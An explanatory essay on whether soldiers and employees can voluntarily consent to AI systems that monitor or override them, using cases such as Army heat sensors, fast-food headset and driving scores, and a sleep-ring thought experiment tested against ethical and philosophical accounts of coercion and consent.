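# Can consent to AI monitoring be voluntary in the military and at work?

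## What does an AI that watches and overrides people do?

AI monitoring uses software to collect data about a person's body, behaviour or communications and draw conclusions from it, such as a fatigue score or a warning that someone is about to fall ill. Armed forces use it on troops in training. Employers use it on delivery drivers, warehouse staff, cashiers and office workers to track their location, keystrokes and tone of voice, and the length and content of their calls. According to Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity*, the world market for employee-monitoring technology should pass $4 billion in 2026. The article also cites a 2022 New York Times investigation that found that eight of the ten largest private employers in the United States tracked the productivity of individual workers, often in real time.

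Some AI systems also override people by blocking, reversing or replacing their decisions. Overrides are much rarer than monitoring, and the most dramatic ones exist only as proposals.

The person who asks a soldier or an employee to accept an AI that monitors or overrides them usually controls their pay and promotion, and can put a soldier's liberty at risk. How much the soldier's or employee's agreement means under those conditions depends partly on what they are agreeing to, which differs a good deal between systems.

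### From a sensor to a decision

Monitoring runs in four steps. A device or program collects data. Software infers something about the person from the data. It passes the inference to someone else as a score, a colour or an alert. Then a person or the software acts on it. People who accept the data collection may know little about the other three steps.

A body sensor that warns of heat illness is a good military example, partly because its purpose is clearly benign. Heatstroke combines a core body temperature of 104 degrees Fahrenheit (40 Celsius) or more with a change in mental state, such as confusion or loss of consciousness, and it can kill. The US military recorded 518 cases in 2025, up from 471 the year before, according to Military Times' *Military heatstroke cases still on the rise as units push tech awareness* (2026). The US Army Research Institute of Environmental Medicine (USARIEM)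 developed the wearable Heat Illness Prevention System (HIPS) to catch these cases early.

A small sensor strapped around the wearer's chest records heart rate, skin temperature and movement. It does not measure core temperature, the most important number, so the software estimates it. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Monitoring System for Preventing Heat Illness* (2024) describes two other indexes the software infers, one of strain on the body and one of lost coordination. To infer lost coordination, the software learns how the wearer normally walks and checks for a marked departure from it. Mark Buller, the Army scientist who developed the system, said in Task & Purpose's *Army’s wearable sensors detect early signs of severe heat injuries* that the gait starts to break down about five minutes before a heat stroke.

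The alert goes to the unit's leaders. South (2024) reported in *Wearable device helps predict heat illness during intense training* that a phone app shows each person in green, yellow or red, and that one user can follow up to 500 people at once. If the unit pairs the sensor with a location device, leaders can also see where everyone is. An instructor who sees red decides whether to pull the person out and start cooling them or to wait.

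MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which built an early prototype, reports that in field trials with more than 14,000 people the system correctly predicted every heat stroke and 70% of other heat injuries. Buller spoke of validation against 30 cases of exertional heat illness, so the perfect result for heat stroke probably rests on a few dozen sick people at most. The laboratory gives no false alarm rate. In Defense One's *New science on heat is changing the future of soldiering* (2026), Lt. Col. David DeGroot, who directs the Army Heat Center, said wearables will not necessarily prevent a heat stroke but can detect one as much as 12 minutes sooner, which leaves time to make it less severe.

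Even here the soldier and the instructor may want different things, and highly motivated soldiers are the most likely to need the sensor and to want it off. DeGroot told Task & Purpose that about 85% of the Army's heat strokes happen on foot marches or runs, many of them timed. A soldier has to cover 12 miles within three hours to earn the expert infantryman's badge. If an instructor stops a soldier at mile ten because of a yellow light, the soldier misses the badge and may feel, perhaps wrongly, that the risk was theirs to take.

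The workplace example is Patty, a voice assistant that Burger King was testing in 500 US restaurants in February 2026, in the headsets that staff already wear at the drive-through. Much of what Patty does is routine, such as reciting recipes and alerting the manager when the drink machine runs low. But Durbin (2026) reported in *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets* that it can also track when employees use words such as "welcome", "please" and "thank you", and share that with managers. According to Deseret News' *Burger King using AI to listen to employees’ conversations* (2026), it listens only from when a customer pulls in until the exchange ends, so it does not take in everything staff say to each other.

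Burger King's system includes all four steps. The headset collects speech, the software turns a count of polite words into a measure of friendliness, and the manager receives the result and may act on it. Burger King says that the purpose is coaching and that the system is "not about scoring individuals". However, managers can ask the assistant how their restaurant scores on friendliness, and the company is working on ways to capture tone as well as words, according to HRD's *Burger King tracks employee friendliness in new AI pilot*. The company's stated purpose protects workers less than a limit on what the system can do would. Each cashier speaks into a headset, so the system could presumably score individuals with little change, and the company could later decide to do so.

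That has already happened with driving at some Domino's stores. *AI Is Monitoring and Scoring Fast-Food Workers' Every Move* (Waite, 2026) describes Corrin Kearney, a delivery driver in North Texas whose store asked drivers to install an app and keep it open during their shifts. Kearney then learned that the app scored every trip from 0 to 100 on acceleration, braking, cornering and speed, and that the store displayed the results on a leaderboard. By Kearney's account, managers write up drivers who score below 85, and those drivers eventually lose access to the Domino's system. Braking hard to avoid a collision can lower a driver's score. Neither Domino's nor Drivosity, the company behind the technology, answered Waite's request for comment. The first two steps resemble those of the heat sensor, but the last is very different because a score largely replaces the judgment an instructor uses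 on a hot march.

### When the machine takes over

The F-16 fighter already has a system that can override its pilot, the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS). Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) shows maintenance crews still working on it in March 2026. The software predicts the aircraft's path from its position and altitude and compares the path with a digital map of the terrain. According to Air Combat Command, which runs the US Air Force's fighter units, the system first prompts the pilot to pull away when a crash looks likely. If the pilot does nothing, it takes control and flies the aircraft clear. Defense One's sponsored article *Lifesaving Auto GCAS Software being integrated into first F-35s* (2020) credited the system with saving ten pilots in nine F-16s by that date.

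Few pilots would object to that. The system steps in mainly when the pilot is distracted, overloaded or unconscious, so it usually acts where the pilot has made no decision and seldom overrules one. It serves a goal that practically every pilot has. The pilot can also overrule the system with the aircraft's own override function. From here on, "override" means the machine overruling the human. The case is harder if any of these features is missing, and the best-known attempt to imagine a case without them starts from a massacre.

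On March 16, 1968, American soldiers under Lieutenant William Calley attacked the Vietnamese village of My Lai on faulty intelligence. They found civilians there, mostly old men, women and children, and killed between 175 and 500 of them. Hugh Thompson, an Army helicopter pilot, saw the killing from the air, landed several times to help the villagers, argued with Calley, and told his crew to shoot the American soldiers if they fired on the people he was trying to rescue. In *Military AI* (2025), Georgetown University's Emelia Probasco, a former naval officer, and Minji Jang, a philosopher, ask what would happen on a future battlefield if a drone were overhead instead of Thompson. Their "Thompson drone" would recognise civilians by computer vision and tell the troops so, by text message or in a realistic voice. They thought such a drone was not yet possible but increasingly plausible.

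In their analysis, how much freedom the machine has and how much it leaves to the soldiers matter more than the drone itself. They use two questions to sort military AI into three roles.

Systems differ in how much discretion they have over goals. A tool has little or none, because it does a set task, as a missile-defence system or an alarm clock does. A coach has more, because it recommends which goals should come first. An alarm clock that suggested finding a job with a later start would be a coach, and so would a drone that advised Calley to hold fire and put protecting civilians above destroying the enemy.

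The system's role also depends on whether people can disregard it. The drone is a coach if the soldiers can ignore it and an enforcer if they cannot, though Probasco and Jang say this is a matter of degree. In their intermediate case, the drone only gives advice, but it records that the commander ignored the advice and reports this to a higher headquarters. The commander is still free to ignore the drone, but less so than if it made no report. Probasco and Jang compare this to a sports coach who can pull a player off the field. At the far end of the range is a drone that threatens to shoot, as Thompson did.

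Some of the systems above fall into unexpected roles under this scheme. Auto GCAS takes over the controls, but it is a tool because its goal is fixed and narrow and the pilot can overrule it. The driving app at Kearney's store never steers the vehicle, but by Kearney's account drivers who disregard its scores lose their work, which puts it close to the drone that reports to headquarters. So a system can control people without overriding them. The three roles also don't emphasize that monitoring usually involves two humans. With the heat sensor, the drill instructor may treat the app as a tool and ignore it, but the recruit receives the instructor's order to stop and may not ignore that.

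Probasco and Jang do not recommend building enforcers. They want commanders to consider how each role would affect their troops' judgment, and they leave several questions open, including whether "consent to deploy with an AI overseer" is enough to count as an exercise of agency. Suppose a soldier knows that the unit's drone will be able to stop its members from firing, and agrees to deploy anyway. Months later, the drone stops that soldier. One view is that the soldier is living under a rule they accepted. Another is that the soldier's own judgment counted for nothing at the one moment it was needed, and that agreeing months earlier does not change this. Whether anyone can bind themselves in advance like this is a hard question. The example also assumes that the soldier really consented, and institutions use the word "consent" very loosely.

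### Five things that go by the name of consent

In the strict sense, consent is permission: someone asks, the person understands what is proposed, and if the person refuses, it does not happen to them. Researchers normally work this way, even with soldiers. For *Impact of cold air exposure on respiratory physiology during light‐to‐moderate physical activity*, a US Army review board approved the plan, and fourteen adults, ten of them active-duty soldiers, gave written consent after the researchers briefed them on the risks. Permission is possible at work too. *Ethics in Design and Implementation of Technologies for Workplace Health Promotion* describes a trial of a body-temperature sensor for firefighters, closely similar to the Army's chest strap. The employer decided whether the trial could take place, but each firefighter then chose whether to take part, and the employer could not make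 anyone wear the sensor or ask for the data.

Notice means telling people that they are being monitored, without asking for their consent. It is still valuable. Daniel Ravid, a management researcher quoted by Scientific American, pooled studies covering more than 23,000 people and found that workers who clearly understood how their employer monitored them, and what it would do with the data, had a greater sense of fairness and more job satisfaction than workers who got little explanation. But a worker can find a policy fair without having had the chance to refuse it.

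An acknowledgement records that someone was given notice. An employee signs the last page of a handbook, or clicks "I agree" on a banner to reach their email. The signature or click is good evidence that they saw the text, or at least had it in front of them, but poor evidence that they would have chosen the monitoring, because the only way to decline is not to log on, and they have to log on to do their job.

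A contract term goes further than acknowledgement because the person agrees to something, and the agreement may be legally binding. But they agree to a whole package of wages, hours and duties that includes a clause about monitoring. They accept it once, often before they know which systems the employer will later buy. Someone who needed the job may well have accepted the clause without wanting it.

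Obeying an order is not consent, though the two can look identical from the outside. USARIEM reports that every Marine recruit in the Crucible, the 56-hour exercise near the end of recruit training, wears the heat sensor while drill instructors and leaders follow the readings. It describes no way for a recruit to decline. Buller told Task & Purpose that no Army-wide rule obliges units to adopt the system, so the unit makes the choice and its recruits then wear the sensor. Many of them are probably glad to have it, but wearing it doesn't show that they are.

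Real cases do not always fit under one heading. Kearney's store asked its drivers to install the app, which sounds like asking permission, but Kearney learned only afterwards that the app scored every trip and so could hardly have agreed to the scoring.

### Two kinds of authority

Soldiers and employees both answer to someone who can make life difficult for them, but in different ways. Disobeying a lawful order is a crime under US military law, and a court-martial can send a soldier to prison for it. Soldiers also enlist for a term of years, and leaving early without permission is an offence too. Military authority still applies to them in the barracks, at the clinic and on weekends.

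An employer has no power of that kind, since employees can resign and refusing to wear a headset is not a crime. But it can dismiss them, and in most of the United States it needs no particular reason. Dismissal may be a nuisance for a worker with savings and other job offers, while a worker with neither may be unable to pay next month's rent. Kearney could delete the app, but would probably have to look for another job. A recruit who takes off the chest strap against orders risks punishment and still has to serve.

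## What makes consent voluntary?

People can make voluntary choices even when dealing with a superior. A private can easily turn down a sergeant's spare concert ticket, and a cashier can decline a lift home from the manager. Philosophers, judges and research ethicists disagree about what must be present, besides a difference in rank, for consent to be involuntary.

An invented example makes their answers easier to compare. A sergeant has a box of rings that track sleep. Each ring records pulse, skin temperature and movement overnight, software turns the readings into a fatigue score, and the sergeant sees every score at six in the morning. The sergeant tells the platoon that wearing one is voluntary. A private named Cole would rather not, since what Cole does at night seems to be nobody else's business, but Cole ends up wearing one. The story has five versions:

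- Leave: anyone who accepts a ring gets an extra day's leave.
- Extra duties: anyone who refuses a ring gets extra duties.
- The list: the sergeant promises and threatens nothing, but quietly writes down who refused.
- Comrades: the sergeant doesn't mind either way, but the rest of the platoon keep on at Cole to join in.
- The order: the sergeant drops the word "voluntary" and orders Cole to wear the ring.

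### What the research codes require

In 1947, judges at Nuremberg who were trying German doctors for experiments on concentration camp prisoners set standards for research on people. *The Nuremberg Code* begins with the rule that a subject's voluntary consent is "absolutely essential". The person must be "so situated as to be able to exercise free power of choice", without force, fraud, deceit, duress, over-reaching or any other "ulterior form of constraint or coercion".

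The order fails this test because Cole has no choice to exercise, and the extra duties look like duress. The other versions are harder because the wording supports two readings. "So situated" concerns the person's position, and a private facing a sergeant is arguably badly placed to choose freely whatever the sergeant does. But the judges also ruled out the "intervention" of force, deceit and the rest, which suggests that consent is involuntary only if somebody does something to the person. Much of the later disagreement is between these two readings.

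In the Belmont Report of 1979, on which American research rules still rest, a US national commission defined coercion as an overt threat of harm that one person intentionally presents to another to get them to comply. It defined undue influence as the use of an excessive or improper reward "or other overture" to get someone to comply.

The extra duties are plainly coercion under these definitions. The day of leave is not coercion, and one day is hardly an excessive reward, but the commission added that an ordinary inducement can become undue if the person is especially vulnerable, as a private who has not seen a newborn child for four months might be. The list contains no overt threat. Comrades have no authority over Cole, but if the sergeant had used them to influence Cole, the commission would probably have objected, since one of its examples of undue influence is influencing someone through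 a close relative.

The commission also wrote that unjustifiable pressure usually comes from people in authority, especially those who can impose sanctions. The sergeant fits that description in every version, so it doesn't identify the versions in which the pressure is unjustifiable. The commission conceded that nobody can state precisely where persuasion ends and undue influence begins.

The Belmont Report classes threatening to withdraw health services "to which an individual would otherwise be entitled" as undue influence, although by its own definition a threat should count as coercion. Taking away what a person was due is a harm, while declining to give them something extra usually isn't. Recognising a threat therefore requires knowing what the person was due, a requirement the definitions don't state.

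### Threat or offer?

Philosophers call that starting point the baseline. Robert Nozick, an American philosopher, used it in a 1969 essay on coercion, which the lecture handout *Coercion* (2026) explains. He compared what would happen under a proposal with the normal course of events. Normally, nothing happens to someone who declines a ring. If the sergeant proposes extra duties for declining, that is a threat because it makes declining worse than normal. If the sergeant proposes extra leave for accepting, that is an offer because it makes accepting better and leaves declining unchanged. Offers, unlike threats, do not normally coerce.

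For the threat to be coercive, the extra duties must make refusing substantially less attractive and must leave Cole worse off. Cole must also know about the threat and take the ring at least partly to avoid the duties. If Cole takes it only because the sergeant looked hurt, the sergeant has made a threat but has not coerced Cole. Nozick did not count "If you say another word, I'll turn my hearing aid off" as coercion, even if it silences the speaker, because a speaker who carries on loses only a listener. Likewise, a sergeant who tells Cole that soldiers without rings won't get a sleep score is not coercing anyone.

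The sergeant's reasons matter too. Suppose that drivers on the night convoy need a fatigue score for safety, so soldiers without rings guard the gate instead. Telling Cole this is a warning if the sergeant would have arranged things this way anyway, and a threat if the sergeant chose gate duty to make refusing unpleasant, though Cole hears the same sentence either way. The handout marks as disputed a case in between, where an employer who really would rather close than deal with a union says so to influence the vote. AI monitoring probably produces many such cases, because once a score exists, people plan the work around it and those without one get the remaining duties.

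Nozick also distinguished coercion from lack of freedom. A person who doesn't know that they would be caught and punished for robbing a bank is not free to rob it, but nobody has coerced them. Cole is in a similar position if the list exists but Cole doesn't know about it. Cole might lose a promotion by refusing, but the list cannot be why Cole accepted. Conversely, if the sergeant threatens extra duties as a bluff, with no power to assign them, Cole may be coerced even though refusing would have done Cole no harm.

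Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer depends largely on what counts as normal, and Nozick's own cases show that this is hard to pin down. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* discusses one in which a dealer who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 now demands a disagreeable task as well. Nozick called this a threat, though the dealer had no duty to sell the drug at all. In another case, a man who beats his slave every day proposes to stop for a day if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what normally happens but a threat compared with what morality requires, and Nozick preferred to call it a threat. His rule was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers when the two differ.

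The dealer's case applies to the leave. If the platoon has always had a day off after a field exercise, and the sergeant now gives it only to soldiers who wear a ring, the leave isn't extra and the proposal is a threat. Even a real bonus can become a threat. After two years of getting leave for wearing the ring, soldiers will have planned family visits around it, and anyone who wants to take the ring off will lose time off they had come to rely on.

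But a proposal is not a threat just because it makes someone worse off than usual. According to a second *Coercion* handout (2026), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out that a merchant who raises prices makes every customer worse off than usual, yet is only making a poorer offer. One solution is to use what people have a right to as the baseline. Alan Wertheimer, a political philosopher who wrote a standard book on coercion, did this, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* adds that he allowed several baselines and chose between them according to the issue at hand. On a baseline of rights, the extra duties are clearly a threat, because a sergeant may assign guard duty but not as a penalty for declining something voluntary.

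The order shows the problem with relying on rights alone. If the sergeant may lawfully give it and the army may lawfully punish disobedience, then Cole faces nothing below the baseline and the order would not be coercive. Nozick made a similar argument about work. He held that an employer does not coerce a worker whose only choices are a bad job and starvation, because the employer acts within their rights. In *Coercive wage offers*, Zimmerman (1981) replied that the debate had been about the worker's freedom, and that if we must settle everyone's rights before we can call something coercion, using the word no longer helps us understand freedom. His reply seems to apply to the order too. Few people think coercion is always unjustified, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, so it is clearer to say that the sergeant coerces Cole and may be justified in doing so.

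In *Coercion and Undue Inducement in Recruitment*, lecture slides for the US National Institutes of Health, Wertheimer (2014) held that payment never coerces, because offers add to a person's options whereas threats reduce them. He and his colleagues had surveyed members of the committees that approve research, 82% of whom agreed that payment is coercive if people feel it leaves them no reasonable alternative to taking part. Wertheimer called this view attractive but mistaken. In his view, a cancer patient who accepts chemotherapy because the alternative is death has not been coerced, and neither has someone who joins a cholera vaccine trial for $3,000. He thought an offer becomes a problem only if it distorts the person's judgment, so that they focus on the gain and overlook the risk.

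On this view the leave is fine unless the thought of a day at home stops Cole from thinking about who will see the data. That kind of distortion seems to be uncommon in research. An open letter with 64 signatories in Bioethics Today's *Pursuing Fair and Just Compensation for Research Participants* described undue influence by money as generally quite rare among adults who can consent for themselves. But researchers mostly pay strangers who can walk away. Cole can tell from the offer of leave what the sergeant wants, and he will need the sergeant's goodwill next month.

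### No acceptable alternative

People can have no real choice even if nobody has threatened them, an idea central to the political philosopher Serena Olsaretti's account. Her *Freedom, Force and Choice* (1998) criticised Nozick for building moral judgments into the idea of a voluntary choice. Bornschein's *Should Libertarians Reject the Free Market?* (2022) reports her own definition, on which a choice is non-voluntary if the person makes it because they believe that all the alternatives are unacceptable. What counts as unacceptable depends on objective well-being rather than personal taste, and one example is going without food, water or shelter.

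*The Concept of Voluntariness* (Colburn 2008) retells two cases used to explain voluntariness. Daisy lives in a city in the desert and wants to leave. Nobody stops her, so she is free to go, but she stays non-voluntarily because she would die on the journey. Wendy lives happily in a city with a fence that nobody can cross. She is not free to leave, but she stays voluntarily because the fence isn't her reason for staying.

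Olsaretti differs most from Wertheimer over work. Econlib's *Trying the Free Market. Part II. Unacceptable* quotes and criticises a passage in which she compares a gunman's victim to a worker who must accept any wage or suffer severe hardship. For her, both choices are non-voluntary because neither person has an acceptable alternative.

Surprisingly, on her account Cole takes the ring voluntarily, even though the sergeant has made an open threat. A few extra nights of guard duty are unpleasant, but they don't threaten anyone's basic needs, so refusing is an acceptable alternative. Colburn, who defends a version of her view, holds that acting to avoid a harm is non-voluntary only if the harm is more than we could reasonably expect someone to bear. So the sergeant may have wronged Cole without making the consent involuntary. But if Cole obeys the order for fear of prison, Cole does not act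 voluntarily.

If a manager politely asks for volunteers to wear the ring, and two workers both think they will lose their jobs if they refuse, the one with savings chooses voluntarily and the one who would lose their home does not. This is plausible as a view of the two workers, but it is awkward for the manager, who usually doesn't know their finances and so can't tell whose consent is voluntary.

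People's beliefs also matter, because the definition depends on their reasons for acting. Colburn imagines Hilda, a bank manager who opens the safe for a robber because she doesn't know the robber's gun is empty. She acts non-voluntarily. Grace faces a loaded gun but thinks it is empty, and she opens the safe because she dislikes her employers, so she acts voluntarily. By the same reasoning, a soldier who wrongly believes that the sergeant's list will lead to discharge and destitution may take the ring non-voluntarily, even if no list exists.

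Colburn and Olsaretti disagree about whether moral reasons can make a choice non-voluntary. If I save a drowning child because doing anything else would be unacceptable, the definition seems to make the rescue non-voluntary. Colburn therefore counts an option as unacceptable only if it would seriously harm the chooser. Olsaretti's reply, also titled *The Concept of Voluntariness*, accepted his point about beliefs but argued that the moral character of the options should also count. A platoon medic who wears the ring because a tired medic endangers the wounded would be a test case, and it seems strange to call that choice involuntary.

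Bornschein raises a more practical objection. If agreements are invalid whenever one side had no acceptable alternative, then no contract that a very poor person signs out of need would be enforceable, and few people would want to make contracts with the very poor. This is a serious problem if courts use the account to decide which contracts to uphold. It matters less for monitoring, because a person whose consent is invalid could keep the job without wearing the ring.

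### Influence that nobody has a right to use

*Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* observes that philosophers since Nozick have mostly asked how a proposal changes the recipient's situation. *Voluntariness of Consent to Research* (Appelbaum, Lidz and Klitzman, 2009) looks mainly at the person applying the pressure. It starts from the legal presumption that a choice is voluntary until someone shows otherwise. In its model, an influence makes a decision involuntary only if the influence is external, intentional and illegitimate, and causes the decision.

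Appelbaum and colleagues argue that an influence generally makes consent involuntary only if it is external and intended to get that consent. A person's own fear or confusion is not external. They cite a US Supreme Court ruling that upheld the confession of a man who said hallucinated voices had told him to confess, since the police had not coerced him. Poverty and workplace culture are external and may profoundly affect a choice, but nobody intends them as a way of getting consent. If they counted, the paper argues, all poor people and everyone who works at an academic medical centre would lose the right to decide about joining research. Appelbaum and colleagues leave room for extraordinary cases, and they grant that such conditions make deliberate pressure easier to apply and harder to detect, particularly in hierarchies.

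Whether pressure is legitimate depends on who applies it. A wife may tell her husband she will leave unless he enters a study that treats his drinking, because spouses are free to end a marriage, but a doctor may not threaten to drop a patient for declining a study, because the doctor owes that patient care. Comrades seem closer to the spouse. They may tease Cole or appeal to loyalty, but they may not threaten to leave Cole without help on patrol. The training card *What does "informed consent" mean?*, which the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory helped to produce, is stricter. It lists fellow service members alongside commanders as a source of undue pressure and calls for steps to prevent it.

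The extra duties meet all four conditions if they are why Cole gave in. If Cole wanted a ring all along, the threat was wrong but the choice was voluntary. Real motives are often mixed. Appelbaum and colleagues interviewed 88 people who had joined clinical trials, including a 36-year-old man whose boss had suggested a substance abuse treatment study. He felt pressure and rated it moderately unfair, five out of ten. He also said that half his motivation was his own and that he was extremely pleased to be in the study. It is hard to say whether his consent was involuntary, and the researchers accept that voluntariness comes in degrees.

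If Cole only imagines that there is a list, the pressure is perceived, not actual. Appelbaum and colleagues think such a choice may still be legally voluntary but ethically troubling, because it rests on a mistake. They propose correcting the mistake, which may work in a clinic. In a platoon, it works only if the soldiers believe the sergeant who tells them there is no list, and the denial may spread the rumor to soldiers who hadn't heard it.

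The model is weakest where the pressure comes from a superior, because it relies on settled norms about what that person may do. Most people agree about what a doctor owes a patient, but there is much less agreement about whether an employer who can dismiss staff for almost any reason may say "wear the ring or find another job". If that is legitimate, then under the model an employee who gives in has consented voluntarily. A lawful order is legitimate almost by definition, so applying the tests mechanically would make Cole's obedience voluntary too. But Appelbaum and colleagues designed the tests for people who had been asked to consent, so it is sensible to conclude that they don't apply to someone who was given an order.

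### Pressure without a threat

Structural coercion is pressure that comes from a person's position in an institution, without a threat from anyone in particular. Allison Whelan, a law professor and bioethicist, applied the idea to the US military in *Testosterone, Informed Consent, and the Military Masculinity Complex* (Petrie-Flom Center, 2026). In July 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced yearly testosterone tests for all service members aged 30 and over. Those with low results would be offered treatment, and Hegseth said accepting it was entirely their choice. He also called testosterone the military's "most decisive tactical advantage".

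Whelan argues that the word "voluntary" is close to meaningless here. A soldier who declines disobeys nobody, but comrades may think less of them and commanders may quietly judge them less ready. The diagnosis also goes into a record that superiors can see. In her account, structural coercion needs only a hierarchy, something at stake, and an institution that has publicly linked a biological marker to professional worth.

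This fits the sleep ring closely, and the list even more closely. Under the Belmont definitions and Nozick's conditions, nothing is wrong if the sergeant never mentions the list, but a private who has served for a year knows without being told that superiors notice things.

The obvious objection is that every job involves hierarchy and stakes. An employee who agrees to swap shifts, join the office football team or take a training course has a boss whose opinion matters. If all these choices are involuntary, the word "involuntary" no longer distinguishes a ring with extra duties attached from one with no conditions. It would also mean telling millions of adults that their agreement never counts. The Belmont commission faced a similar dilemma with prisoners, since refusing to let them volunteer for research is disrespectful, but letting them volunteer exposes them to subtle coercion. *Distinguishing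 appropriate from inappropriate conditions on research participation* (2022) argues that people can choose voluntarily in circumstances they would never have picked.

Whelan's version is narrower than the objection supposes. It applies to the ring if a commander has been telling the troops that well-rested soldiers win wars, but not to the football team, because nobody has announced that playing on it predicts professional worth. She also proposes remedies, such as using a clinician outside the chain of command and keeping the diagnosis out of fitness reports, which would make little sense if rank alone ruined consent.

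Even so, pressure on a soldier doesn't by itself show that the soldier did not consent. *How Payment For Research Participation Can Be Coercive* (2019) separates coercion that undermines consent from "coercion as subjection", a harm that a person can suffer even though their consent remains valid. Structural coercion looks more like the second kind in most cases. Its main lesson may be that agreement under pressure is weak evidence of what a person wants. Some of the soldiers who raise a hand for a ring really want one, but a sergeant looking at thirty raised hands can't tell which.

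The table sets out how Cole's choice comes out on each account.

| Version | Belmont Report | Nozick and Wertheimer | Olsaretti | Appelbaum and colleagues | Structural coercion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | Voluntary, unless the reward is excessive for Cole | Voluntary, if the leave is truly extra | Voluntary | Voluntary | Doubtful |
| Extra duties | Involuntary | Involuntary | Voluntary, unless the duties do serious harm | Involuntary, if they caused the choice | Involuntary |
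| The list | No overt threat, so probably voluntary | Voluntary, unless Cole knows of it as a tacit threat | Voluntary, unless Cole fears ruin | Voluntary, unless the sergeant uses it as pressure | Doubtful at best |
| Comrades | Usually voluntary | Voluntary, unless they make threats | Voluntary, unless refusing would do serious harm | Voluntary, unless they go beyond what comrades may do | Doubtful |
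| The order | Involuntary | Involuntary on a normal baseline, disputed on a baseline of rights | Involuntary, if Cole fears serious punishment | Tests don't apply, as nobody asked | Involuntary |

The accounts disagree partly because they answer different questions. Appelbaum and colleagues' account is best for judging whether the sergeant did something wrong, and Olsaretti's is better for judging whether it is fair to hold Cole to the agreement. The idea of structural coercion is most useful to whoever designs the programme. In practice, the list of who is wearing a ring matters most, because few organisations will threaten people over a ring but many will keep such a list.

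### Voluntary but uninformed

Suppose the sergeant offers no reward, sets no penalty and keeps no list. Cole's comrades don't care who takes a ring, and Cole takes one because it might help with poor sleep. Eight months later the manufacturer updates the software, which now uses the same pulse and temperature readings to estimate whether the wearer has been drinking and sends the estimate to the sergeant. Nobody has pressured Cole, but Cole did not agree to a report on alcohol.

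Being free to choose and knowing what one is choosing are separate conditions. *The Nuremberg Code* requires both, and says the person must know the nature, duration and purpose of the experiment before accepting. The Belmont commission likewise listed information and comprehension alongside voluntariness. Appelbaum and colleagues point out that a voluntary decision can still be uninformed or unwise. Deception, however, undermines both conditions. The Nuremberg judges counted fraud and deceit among the things that destroy free choice, so if the sergeant knew about the planned update and hid it, Cole's choice was neither informed nor free. If nobody foresaw the update, only the information was missing.

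A person consents to an act "under a certain description", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* puts it. A patient who agrees to an examination for cancer has not agreed to the same touch for another purpose. *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy* similarly describes consent as waiving a person's protections in limited ways and for particular contexts. Cole wears the same ring after the update, and it collects the same data, but the description has changed from "tracks sleep" to "tracks sleep and drinking".

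AI makes this hard to avoid because the inferences drawn from a sensor's data can change while the sensor stays the same. Corrin Kearney's store could have told its drivers that the app scored their trips, but nobody could have told Cole about an inference that did not yet exist.

The army could ask at the start for consent to any inference the software may later draw. The British training card allows something similar in medicine, where patients can consent to a new therapy if they know that some of its effects are unknown and the expected benefits outweigh the risks. But a drug's unknown effects are properties of the drug, while the unknown inferences from a ring depend on what the manufacturer chooses to build and the army chooses to buy, so Cole would be agreeing to whatever purposes they might come to have.

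Or the sergeant could ask for consent again after each update. Cole would then know what the ring measures, but would be under more pressure to agree than the first time. Cole has worn the ring for eight months, and the sergeant now plans the night convoy around its scores. If Cole took it off the week it started to report drinking, the sergeant would learn nearly as much as from the report itself.

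## Why is it hard to say no to a superior?

Cole could refuse the sergeant's ring in a few words, and in some versions of the story there would be no obvious consequences. In experiments, far fewer people refuse requests than outsiders expect. People who only imagine such a request tend to think that anyone who minded would refuse. Nearly all of these experiments, though, involve requests from strangers rather than superiors.

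### Handing over a phone

Much of the evidence comes from research on police searches. More than 90% of police searches in the United States rest on the person's consent rather than a warrant or probable cause, according to *Citizens found to often act against self-interest in granting police consent* (Greco, 2024). A judge who reviews such a search has to decide whether a reasonable person would have felt free to refuse. Roseanna Sommers and Vanessa Bohns suspected that judges get this wrong because they aren't the ones being asked. They argued this in the Yale Law Journal in 2019 and reported three further experiments in *Consent searches and underestimation of compliance* (Sommers and Bohns, 2024).

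In the first of these, research assistants asked people to unlock their phones and let them read the search history, and 92% agreed. When Sommers and Bohns described the request to a second group, only 27% said they would agree. They found a similar gap when the assistants asked to search bags, and again in a more representative sample, even when they paid people for accurate predictions.

Bohns told Greco that two weeks passed before anyone refused to hand over a phone. In one of the experiments, about 95% of people agreed to the search. Outsiders guessed 44%, and even people who had faced the request themselves guessed only 67%. A soldier who likewise underestimates the pressure to agree will see the rings on others in the platoon and conclude that everyone else wanted one.

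The gap probably exists partly because people who met the assistant saw that the request was harmless, while people who only heard about it pictured something worse. But Schlund, Sommers and Bohns (2024), in *Giving people the words to say no leads them to feel freer*, point out that participants in the earlier phone experiments overwhelmingly agreed but said they would have preferred not to.

Schlund and colleagues trace the difficulty largely to manners. Refusing can imply that the asker has bad intentions, and few people have a polite phrase ready. Promising that refusal carries no penalty doesn't solve this, because people worry about giving offence. So the researchers tested the effect of supplying a phrase. An experimenter held out a basket and asked each of 174 people at a US university to unlock their phone and hand it over to be taken out of the room "to check for some things". All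 of them heard that they could refuse without affecting their payment or participation, and half also heard that they could refuse by saying "I'd rather not".

The phrase made people feel freer to refuse, with an average rating of 4.71 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.25 without it. Its effect on what people did is less certain. In the first experiment, 70% handed over the phone with the phrase and 80% without it. In a second experiment, with 323 people and slightly longer scripts, the figures were 78% and 83%. The difference falls just short of statistical significance even when the researchers pool the two experiments.

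These scores don't fit well with the idea that participants felt trapped. Even without the phrase, the average was a little above the middle of the scale, so many people gave up an unlocked phone while feeling moderately free to keep it. But they may have meant only that nobody would have stopped them from refusing, which is also true of Cole. Either way, a sergeant who adds "it's voluntary" probably doesn't relieve much of the pressure. Schlund and colleagues cite earlier research in which people tended to agree more often when reminded that they were free to refuse.

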